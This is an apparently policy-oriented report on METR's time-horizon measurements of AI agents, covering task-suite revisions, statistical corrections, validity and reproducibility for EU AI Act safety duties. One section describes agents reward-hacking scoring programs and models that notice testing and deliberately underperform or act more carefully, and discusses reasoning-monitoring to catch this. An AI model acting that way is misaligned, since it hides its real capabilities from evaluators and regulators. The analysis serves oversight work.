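A model's time horizon can change when METR changes its tasks or statistics, even if the model, the scaffold and the budget stay the same. The revisions since 2025 have changed some models' horizons by more than half, but they have had a smaller effect on the measured pace of progress.

| Date | Revision | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
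| March 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0, with 170 tasks | Horizons double about every seven months from 2019 |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks and new testing software | GPT-5 rises 55%, one version of GPT-4 falls 57% |
| March 2026 | Correction of an error in the curve fitting | Recent models' 50% horizons fall by up to 20% |
| May 2026 | Notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable | The figures stay the same, but the highest no longer count as reliable |
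| November 2026 | A new suite (TH2) with much longer and more open-ended tasks | Horizons double about every 3.6 months |

### New tasks, same models

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The alterations changed a task's description, its human time, or both. METR usually removed or altered a task because people found the description confusing, agents could easily cheat, or the scoring program had errors. Only 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, stayed the same.

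METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite. It lists the old and new figures side by side for seven of them.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
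| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models had not changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the tasks and to chance variation between runs, and only a small part to the new testing software. METR ran GPT-4 (0314) on the old software both times and its horizon still fell by a third, which supports this explanation.

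Six of the seven new figures lie within the old 95% confidence intervals, and the figure for GPT-4 (1106) is just outside its interval. This is limited reassurance, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so the results should have moved much less.

Comparisons between models changed too. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice GPT-5's under version 1.0, but one and a half times GPT-5's under version 1.1. The later GPT-4's lead on the earlier one, which had been more than 50%, almost disappeared. Comparisons are therefore reliable only between models tested on the same version.

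The larger suite made the results look more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, mostly because METR now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. But only five of these long tasks had a measured human time, one fewer than before, so part of the added precision rests on estimated times that nobody has checked against a person doing the task.

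### A steeper trend

Measured horizons fell for the oldest models in the comparison and rose for the newest, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the apparent yearly growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and instead combined their old figures with the new ones for later models, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier estimate.

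Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than twice the largest shift ErnestScribbler got from changing the human times. The trend therefore depends more on the choice of tasks than on errors in timing people.

METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall, and enough so to justify a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". A regulator may find this change harder to accept than a research group does, because the same name now refers to a slightly different measure.

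### The regularisation error

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Instead of the maximum-likelihood fit that METR had described, the program had been maximising this quantity:

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. METR had set C to 10. The second term penalises steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Here there was no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, and the penalty made every curve slightly too flat.

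The effect depended on how capable the agent was. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve, where success is common. If the curve is too flat, it reaches 50% at too long a task length, and the horizon is overestimated. For a weak agent, the data mainly determine the lower part, so a curve that is too flat makes the horizon too short. Agents in the middle of the range were less affected. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all models.

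METR's program still contains the penalty, but with C set to 100,000 it makes no practical difference. According to a note on the correction for METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is small compared with the confidence intervals, but the error always shifted the results of the strongest models in the same direction, and it grew as agents approached the limits of the suite.

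### Seven figures for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. The correction lowered the estimate to just under 12 hours. The March note then recalculated the horizon under other assumptions, several of which seem as reasonable as METR's own.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14 hours 30 minutes |
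| After the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Corrected, with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
| Corrected, with the same slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected and adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Corrected, private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

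For most models, leaving out the public tasks, roughly 15% of the suite, changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 12 hours to seven, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks on which the model did very well. If those scores are as legitimate as METR believes, the drop mainly shows how much a few long tasks can affect the estimate. Excluding public tasks also makes the model look less capable, so it isn't necessarily the cautious choice in a safety test.

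The strangest figure, nine hours, comes from assuming that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improves on its real performance but cuts its 50% horizon by a quarter, because without those early failures the curve can be much steeper, and a steeper curve reaches 50% sooner. The 80% horizon rises as expected, nearly doubling to over two hours. Among the models in the analysis, only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon in this way, probably because it was closest to the suite's upper limit. The suite had too few hard tasks to constrain the far end of its curve.

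One analysis tried 11 alternatives to METR's curve. Some allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others follow the data without assuming a particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them give a shorter 50% horizon than METR's curve.

To compare the alternatives, the author left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The best predictions came from giving all models the same slope. On this evidence, the estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes is at least as well supported as the official 12 hours. However, the test covers the whole suite, and most of its tasks are far shorter than eight hours, so it provides less evidence about which curve is right for the longest tasks.

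### Errors in the human times

The tasks with the longest recorded times in the suite are probably long, but a little shorter than recorded, because a task is more likely to be in this group if the person who did it was slow or the person who estimated its time guessed too high. This error would make the strongest agents' measured horizons too long.

Treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some horizons remain above eight hours, so greatly exaggerated task lengths cannot be the only source of the high figures.

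The March note also uses a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds random errors to those already in the human times and measures how the horizon changes. More noise generally meant a longer horizon for Opus 4.6. Extending this relationship back to zero noise gives the estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the official figure.

The extrapolation is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data probably contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. According to the note, the true correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Encouragingly, after this adjustment, METR's curve and three alternatives all give horizons between about 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 50 minutes on the full suite, so much of the disagreement between curves may come from noisy task lengths.

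Some corrections raise the result. Combining the SIMEX adjustment with ErnestScribbler's increase of 28–47% for failed human attempts would put Opus 4.6 at about 10 or 11 hours, close to its original estimate. This combination is crude because the two calculations overlap, but it is a reason not to treat the result of any single correction as the true horizon.

Every figure in the table except the last is well within METR's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the last is at its lower edge. According to the March note, the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

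### The 16-hour limit

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best agents usually failed. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Version 1.1 had more long tasks, but none over 30 hours, and METR acknowledged when releasing it that the newest models already failed relatively few tasks.

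In March, Cotra described the suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added the 16-hour notice and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page. The 16-hour limit is well below the length of the longest task because one or a few tasks are not enough to determine the curve's position.

An agent that passes nearly every task in a saturated suite can do many tasks of eight hours or more, but the suite cannot show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Small decisions, such as how to count attempts to cheat, then have enormous effects on the estimate, which probably partly explains why METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were so far apart. Saturation also affects the strongest models first, which are the ones regulators most need to know about.

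### Longer tasks in November

METR responded with the new suite, which Kinniment and colleagues presented on 20 November 2026. They describe a narrower purpose than Kwa and colleagues did in 2025. The evaluations are now meant to provide evidence about abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development, rather than about software work in general. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, such as designing new evaluations.

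Newsroom America reports that people had also done the tasks in the suite, and that their times again determine each task's difficulty. However, it calls the lengths of the added tasks estimates, and METR's report has an appendix on both estimating difficulty and timing people. The new suite therefore appears to combine measured and estimated times, as the old one did.

METR probably did not time several people on every long task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work. Doing this for 20 tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts behind the original paper combined. Unless METR spent far more on baselines than before, its time figures for the longest tasks probably still depend heavily on estimates.

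*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year.

Whether progress has sped up depends on which estimates are compared. The original paper gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, although both news reports say the original chart showed four months. Four months is closer to version 1.1's result for models since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is shorter than version 1.1's 131 days for models since 2023, longer than its 89 days for models since 2024, and almost identical to version 1.0's 109 days for models since 2024. The estimates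 differ between versions and periods by as much as any change in the trend that one might hope to detect.

Changes of tasks also make forecasts hard to compare with later results. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress seems to have reached the upper end of this range. But Cotra made the forecast when METR was using an older task suite, on which a 40-hour result would not have counted as reliable.

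A result of about 40 hours is two and a half times the old limit, but at the reported growth rate, agents improve by that factor in less than five months. Even a suite with ten times the old limit would last only about a year longer. METR can keep up by writing longer tasks, but the longer the tasks, the more it costs to time people on them.

### One method or several?

The basic concept, measuring agents by how long their tasks take people, has stayed the same. Version 1.1 also kept the logistic curve, and the March correction brought the calculation closer to the method METR had described all along.

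The exponential trend has also held. METR found that it fitted the original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The trend is a finding rather than part of the method, so METR could measure a slowdown in the same way.

There is also some doubt about what the steady trend means. Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that doubling the human time always makes a task harder by the same amount, and instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the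 same proportional growth in the horizon has since required larger gains in ability. Their estimates also predicted results better than METR's on tasks left out of the fit, which supports the finding.

The January and March revisions look like refinements of one method. METR measured the same models on both suites and published the data for both. When statistical offices replace the basket of goods behind a price index, they similarly price the old and new baskets for the same period and use the overlap to join the two series.

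The November suite is closer to a successor. It keeps the earlier versions' idea of the time horizon, but its tasks are much longer, some are more open-ended, and METR chose them to answer a narrower question. In the terms of the legal analysis, the kind of evaluation has been stable since 2025, but the protocol has changed at least twice.

No fixed formula can convert results from one version to another. Moving from version 1.0 to 1.1 multiplied GPT-5's horizon by 1.55 and that of GPT-4 (1106) by 0.43. The only reliable way to compare an old model with a new one is to run both on the same suite, which is not always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. A provider that relies on time horizons for the EU Code of Practice's comparison with an earlier, safe model would therefore have to keep that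 model available to retest whenever the suite changes.

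## Do the results show what an agent can do outside the test?

Retesting old models keeps scores comparable when a suite changes, but a safety assessment also needs scores that predict what agents can do on tasks that weren't written for a test. This is called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. The evidence that time horizons have it is fairly good for software work with a clear goal and weaker for other kinds of work.

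### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Nguyen and Fithian list the conditions that must hold for a time horizon to be valid. The tasks must represent real work. One number for each agent's ability and one for each task's difficulty must be enough to predict success. Human time must mean the same thing from task to task, and testers must measure it well. Human time must also predict how hard tasks are for agents, and a given increase in it should add the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested the last two conditions on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models, and assumed the rest.

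One of their models changes a single part of METR's formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α is the agent's ability and β is a slope that all agents share. METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, which makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of f from the data, assuming only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

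The time people took on a task predicted its difficulty for agents well over the whole suite, but difficulty barely changed among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't explain why. One possible cause is the time people spend reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which lengthens a task without making it harder for an agent. Kwa and colleagues found that this took up a large part of many tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

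Because of this stretch, multiplying the horizon by a given factor does not always reflect the same gain in ability. The estimated horizons change most for six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

This problem affects the published chart less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of α to fit METR's axis, the points almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's figures therefore seem to track ability well, even where the label in minutes is wrong. But even if the chart shows roughly how far apart two models are, it can be wrong about which tasks the weaker one can do.

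Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. On this view, nobody can tell from a chart whether progress is exponential. That is a serious problem for forecasters, but it matters less to a regulator who wants to know whether a new model is more capable than an earlier one, because answering that only requires ranking the models correctly.

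### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

People have also used horizon curves to infer how agents fail. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human, so its chance of success has a half-life. Ord and others later concluded from the shape of the curves that the risk declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the first few hours would have a good chance of finishing a very long project.

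Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose that an agent never fails on half of all tasks, and that on the other half its chance of success halves with every hour the task would take a human. Its overall success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and about 56% on three-hour tasks. The apparent risk of failure falls from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, but the risk does not fall during any single task. The agent fails only on the hard tasks, so the easy ones make up a growing share of its successes as tasks get longer.

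Running each task more than once can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In the example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is 62.5%, the same as the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao shows that, under certain assumptions, a constant risk always produces this match at double the length. If the risk rises during a task, the match comes at a shorter length, and if it falls, at a longer one.

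Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no statistically clear decline in risk for any model. In the older data, all five leading models matched at less than double the length. They still did when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, so a technical fault in one batch could not explain the agreement. In the newer data, nine of ten leading models did so on the full set of tasks, but none did on only the tasks with measured human times.

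A rising risk would fit the idea that errors accumulate, but it would also appear if the difficulty of tasks grew faster than the time humans take to complete them. METR has never tested one task at several lengths, so its data cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations. Zhao's method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and neither assumption is certain.

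The uncertainty has little effect on a 50% horizon within the range of the suite, but it greatly affects predictions from that horizon about how an agent would do on a month-long project, or how often it would succeed where it must almost never fail.

### Other kinds of work

METR's suite is narrow. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), version 1.1 consists of 157 HCAST tasks, five RE-Bench tasks and 66 software actions that take less than a minute. By contrast, GDPval's 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations.

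When METR applied its method to other fields, it found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which an agent has to work from what is on a screen, partly because of poor perception. An agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. One of the original paper's main authors estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

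In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this correlation is low for questions about videos. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee, Harris and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations to study a broad range of text-based labour-market tasks. Success fell much less steeply with task length than in METR's data, even for the models with the steepest curves.

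When the curve is flat, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. With METR's formula and a slope of 1, an agent that improves from 50% to 60% on two-hour tasks raises its horizon from two hours to three. With a slope of 0.2, the same improvement raises it to about 15 hours. In fields with flat curves, the success rate on a defined set of tasks is more informative than a horizon.

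Software tasks are not uniform either. In SWE-Lancer, its set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the model's success rate, even though price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes. The METR author reports that they still don't know why.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Automatic scoring can also make agents look better than they are. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of their projects' conventions.

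If reviewers rejected half of an agent's passing work at every task length, the agent would succeed 50% of the time overall only on tasks where it always passed the tests, and its 50% horizon would fall almost to zero. This is an extreme case, since short tasks leave less room for bad code. Maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people, so a fair comparison would have them judge both kinds of code without knowing which was which.

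Training probably widens the gap between passing a test and doing the job. Developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Any task that a program can score can be used for this training. METR points out that to keep an automatically scored test from overestimating real-world performance, testers would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check for correctness.

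METR's November tests included such work. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at rating arguments.

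The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. Either way, the agents are improving at this kind of work, though nobody can yet say how quickly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Researchers have to read each proposal and may disagree about it, whereas a program can score a thousand runs of an automatically graded task in a day.

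### Records of real work

A more direct check is how often agents succeed at real work. OpenAI published such figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company estimated how often its agents completed, without human intervention, the tasks researchers gave them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
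|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last two rows are a rough calculation with METR's formula, which treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. Two points are the minimum for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data.

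Even so, test results are much higher. On METR's new suite, leading models can finish tasks that take people about 40 hours, or a working week, which is about 18 times the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures for October.

The implied 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, which is slower than on METR's new suite but still fast. The 80% horizon barely moved. Someone could therefore cite the first figure to argue that real-world progress is rapid, or the second to argue that it has stalled. The success rates are a safer basis for either argument. They rose a lot on both groups of tasks, although the mix of tasks changed over the period, and researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate.

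Results also varied widely within OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A single horizon for "AI research" would hide this difference.

Agents can be useful even when their success rate is low, because researchers can run several at once, discard the failures and keep what works. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement, which fits METR's results on designing evaluations.

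### Are the charts wrong?

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these records discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the 80% horizons implied by internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmarks. The benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, which is close to the rough calculation above, and 9 minutes at Google.

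Naam argues that benchmark designers have to choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out the messiness of real work. METR has long said the same about its own tasks. This choice of tasks surely explains part of the gap, but several other differences also contribute.

The long horizons in this comparison are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units, not measured directly, so they include the error of that conversion. The conversion is particularly unreliable for horizons longer than METR's older suite could measure.

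The human times probably aren't comparable either. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's and Google's times are for their own staff, they are for people who already know the code. METR once found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make the same repairs. At that rate, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might take one of METR's participants between one hour and three and a half, and a gap of 33 to 41 times would shrink to about 2 to 8 times. METR's comparison covered only a few repairs, so the exact range is unreliable, but familiarity with the project could account for much of the gap.

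Real work also differs from the test because it includes impossible tasks, which is one of the objections Naam responds to. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to pursue an idea that cannot work. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time. A good but imperfect agent would reach 80% only on tasks so short that it never failed a possible one, so its 80% horizon could be close to zero. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but they are common in real work. The 80% horizon is therefore a poor choice for the comparison, and the roughly 18-fold gap at the 50% horizon is probably more informative.

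The success rate could depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. They may hand over only tasks they expect an agent to manage, which would raise the rate, or keep trying harder ones as they come to trust the agents, which would lower it. Some will also step in after ten minutes because it is quicker, even though the agent might have recovered on its own.

Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon does not mean an agent can take over a week of an employee's work. METR's chart measures performance on well-specified tasks compared with people who also start without context, and Naam's point does not make it wrong about that. An agent in a company usually lacks context too, so it does worse than an employee who has it. This limits current agents, though better documentation or longer memory could reduce the problem without changing the skills METR tests.

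Google's and OpenAI's records are also harder to check and compare than test suites, because outsiders cannot see the tasks, the human times or the rule for counting a success, and other companies use different measures. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. The Rundown AI notes that this figure covers work done under human supervision, weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Nobody can tell from the two figures which company's agents are better.

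### Cheating and awareness of being tested

An agent's behaviour during a test can also distort the result. If testers count a reward-hacking run as a success, they overstate what the agent can do honestly, but counting it as a failure may understate this, because the agent might have managed the task without the shortcut. Testers can close the loophole and run the task again, but the agent may find another. The counting method can change the result enormously, as it did in METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

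For some risks, the cheating is relevant evidence. An agent that finds a flaw in a scoring program and exploits it without being asked has shown a skill that would also help it get around a company's security controls. A rule that only deletes such runs discards this evidence.

Models can also notice that they are being tested, because the tasks are unusually tidy, the computer environment often looks artificial, and some instructions mention a score or a token limit. A model that notices could deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous and avoid restrictions. It could also behave more carefully than in ordinary use, which would make it look safer or more reliable than it is. Evaluators could not detect either problem from the scores alone.

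Evaluators therefore look at how the agent reached its result. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators search this text for signs that the model suspects it is being tested, plans to fail or is looking for a way around the scoring. METR had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

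The written reasoning is useful only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. A developer could weaken the check, even by accident, by training the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless. METR therefore also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. Because METR relied on these answers, the check depends partly on OpenAI's honesty.

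Testers have other methods that depend less on what the model writes. They can compare the model's performance on similar tasks and look for failures that are inconsistent with its other results. They can also train the model further on the same kind of task, since a model that is holding back should improve after very little training. None of these methods is conclusive, and METR expected that extending its approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

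### Which errors matter for a safety duty?

Article 55 requires providers to look for systemic risks, and for this purpose it is worse for a test to understate a model's ability than to overstate it. If a test makes a dangerous model look harmless, the provider may release it without the safeguards it needs, whereas the opposite error wastes the provider's money on precautions and may make customers wait.

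Tidy tasks, automatic scoring and training on similar problems mostly make agents look more capable than they are in everyday work. These faults are acceptable if a provider uses the result as an upper limit, as METR did in 2025. An agent that can't complete well-specified tasks of a certain length is unlikely to complete messier versions of them. Naam's findings strengthen this argument, even though they undermine forecasts of how soon AI will replace researchers.

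The upper limit holds only for the kinds of work in the suite, though. Visual computer use was much harder for agents than software, but an untested field could just as well be easier. The choice of tasks can also hide strengths. Like most benchmark developers, METR mainly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but might within a year or two, so the suite probably lacks long tasks that agents can already do easily.

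Deliberate underperformance is more dangerous than any fault in the tasks because it would lower the scores of exactly those models with capabilities to conceal. Poor elicitation also lowers scores, though unintentionally. A provider that relies on a low score should therefore have to show that it checked for both.

The 50% success rate can also mislead. A company that wants to automate its research needs agents that succeed most of the time, but a criminal who can try a cyberattack on many targets may need only one success in ten. Under METR's formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has a 10% horizon of 18 hours if the slope is 1, and 78 hours if the slope is 0.6. Trying again on the same target helps less than these figures suggest. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected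 if the runs were independent. An attacker would therefore do better to switch to another target. A test that reports only the 50% horizon leaves out the risk from attackers who can try many targets and need only a few successes.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a problem for safety margins. METR's 2025 assessment projected the horizon six months ahead from past growth, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect tasks longer than those in the current data to continue the roughly straight line. If tasks between 30 hours and several weeks were about equally hard for agents, a small gain in ability could extend a model's horizon across the whole range, and a projection based on earlier growth would be far too low.

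## Is there a standardised protocol that others can repeat?

Article 55 requires "standardised protocols and tools", and a test is hardly standardised if only its inventors can run it. To repeat each other's work, two laboratories need the same software, the same tasks with known reference results, and the same written procedure. The software for long-horizon evaluations is widely available, but most of METR's tasks are secret, and the official guidance is either in draft or written for simpler tests.

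### Software and calculations

The closest thing to common infrastructure is Inspect, AISI's open-source framework. It sends requests to the model, handles errors and records every step, so testers don't have to write this software themselves. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises outside testers to use a framework such as Inspect or Moonshot. Home-made software tends to add its own errors and is harder for others to reuse.

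METR switched from its older software to Inspect in January 2026, and the switch significantly changed the success rates of two models. But laboratories that use Inspect can still choose different scaffolds, token budgets and pass marks.

METR also publishes its analysis code and the raw data from its runs, so anyone can recalculate a horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian did without running any agents. But rerunning the code also repeats any errors in it. Anyone who did so before March 2026 would have reproduced the mistake in METR's curve fitting and could have taken the matching result as confirmation.

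### Why most of the tasks are secret

Repeating the measurement itself requires the tasks, and only about 15% of METR's suite is public. If tasks and solutions are on the internet, the next model may be trained on them, and a high score could then reflect memory more than ability. For this reason, the Network suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private.

But outsiders cannot inspect a secret task to see whether its instructions are clear, its scoring program works or its human time is plausible. Such faults are common and were the usual reason METR removed or altered tasks in January. Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make evaluation work harder for others to examine or build on.

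Even running a private task can leak it, because the text goes to whichever company operates the model. METR therefore tests openly available models only through providers that agree to retain no data. A leaked month-long task is also harder to replace than an exam question, which a tester can rewrite in an afternoon, because the new task needs a new human baseline.

One compromise is to show the tasks in confidence to somebody trustworthy. Under the EU Code of Practice, this can meet the reproducibility requirement. Another is for a public body to hold the secret data and test everyone's models. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a platform in July that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

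Confidential access seems good enough for Article 55, which is meant to let a regulator check a provider's tests. The regulator can do that without the public seeing the tasks, but it needs the staff and computers to rerun at least some of the tests, and the AI Office's evaluation unit is small.

A new laboratory could check its set-up by running a model that others have already measured and looking for a mistake if its score is far from theirs. Public suites such as Terminal-Bench allow this, as long as the old model is still available and unchanged. The Network warns that different companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money.

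A model's name may not identify it precisely enough either. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

The tasks METR added in November that require judgement are even harder to repeat, because researchers elsewhere might score the same work differently. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a lead author on the HAL study, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. Such tasks probably bring the tests closer to real research, but they also make them harder to repeat.

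### Time, money and people

A laboratory that cannot get METR's tasks has to make its own, and timing people on them is a large part of the cost. METR pays its human participants at least $50 an hour, so Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At four attempts per task, which is typical of METR's suite, 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000 in wages. That excludes the cost of writing the tasks, and some attempts would fail and give no usable time.

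A large AI company could easily afford this, though a university group probably could not. Recruiting programmers may be harder than paying them. Lee expects many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on a test task.

Once the tasks exist, testing a model takes much less work. METR usually needs one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs, well within the Code's 20 business days, so a provider could hardly argue that the procedure takes too long.

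Capacity is a bigger problem for the few organisations that test everybody's models. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon. It gives priority to evaluations that will inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI, and tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. If the law required every provider to obtain a time horizon from METR, some would have to wait for reasons unrelated to their models. A legal protocol would therefore need several organisations with access to the same tasks, or an accepted way to make equivalent tasks.

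### Do independent measurements agree?

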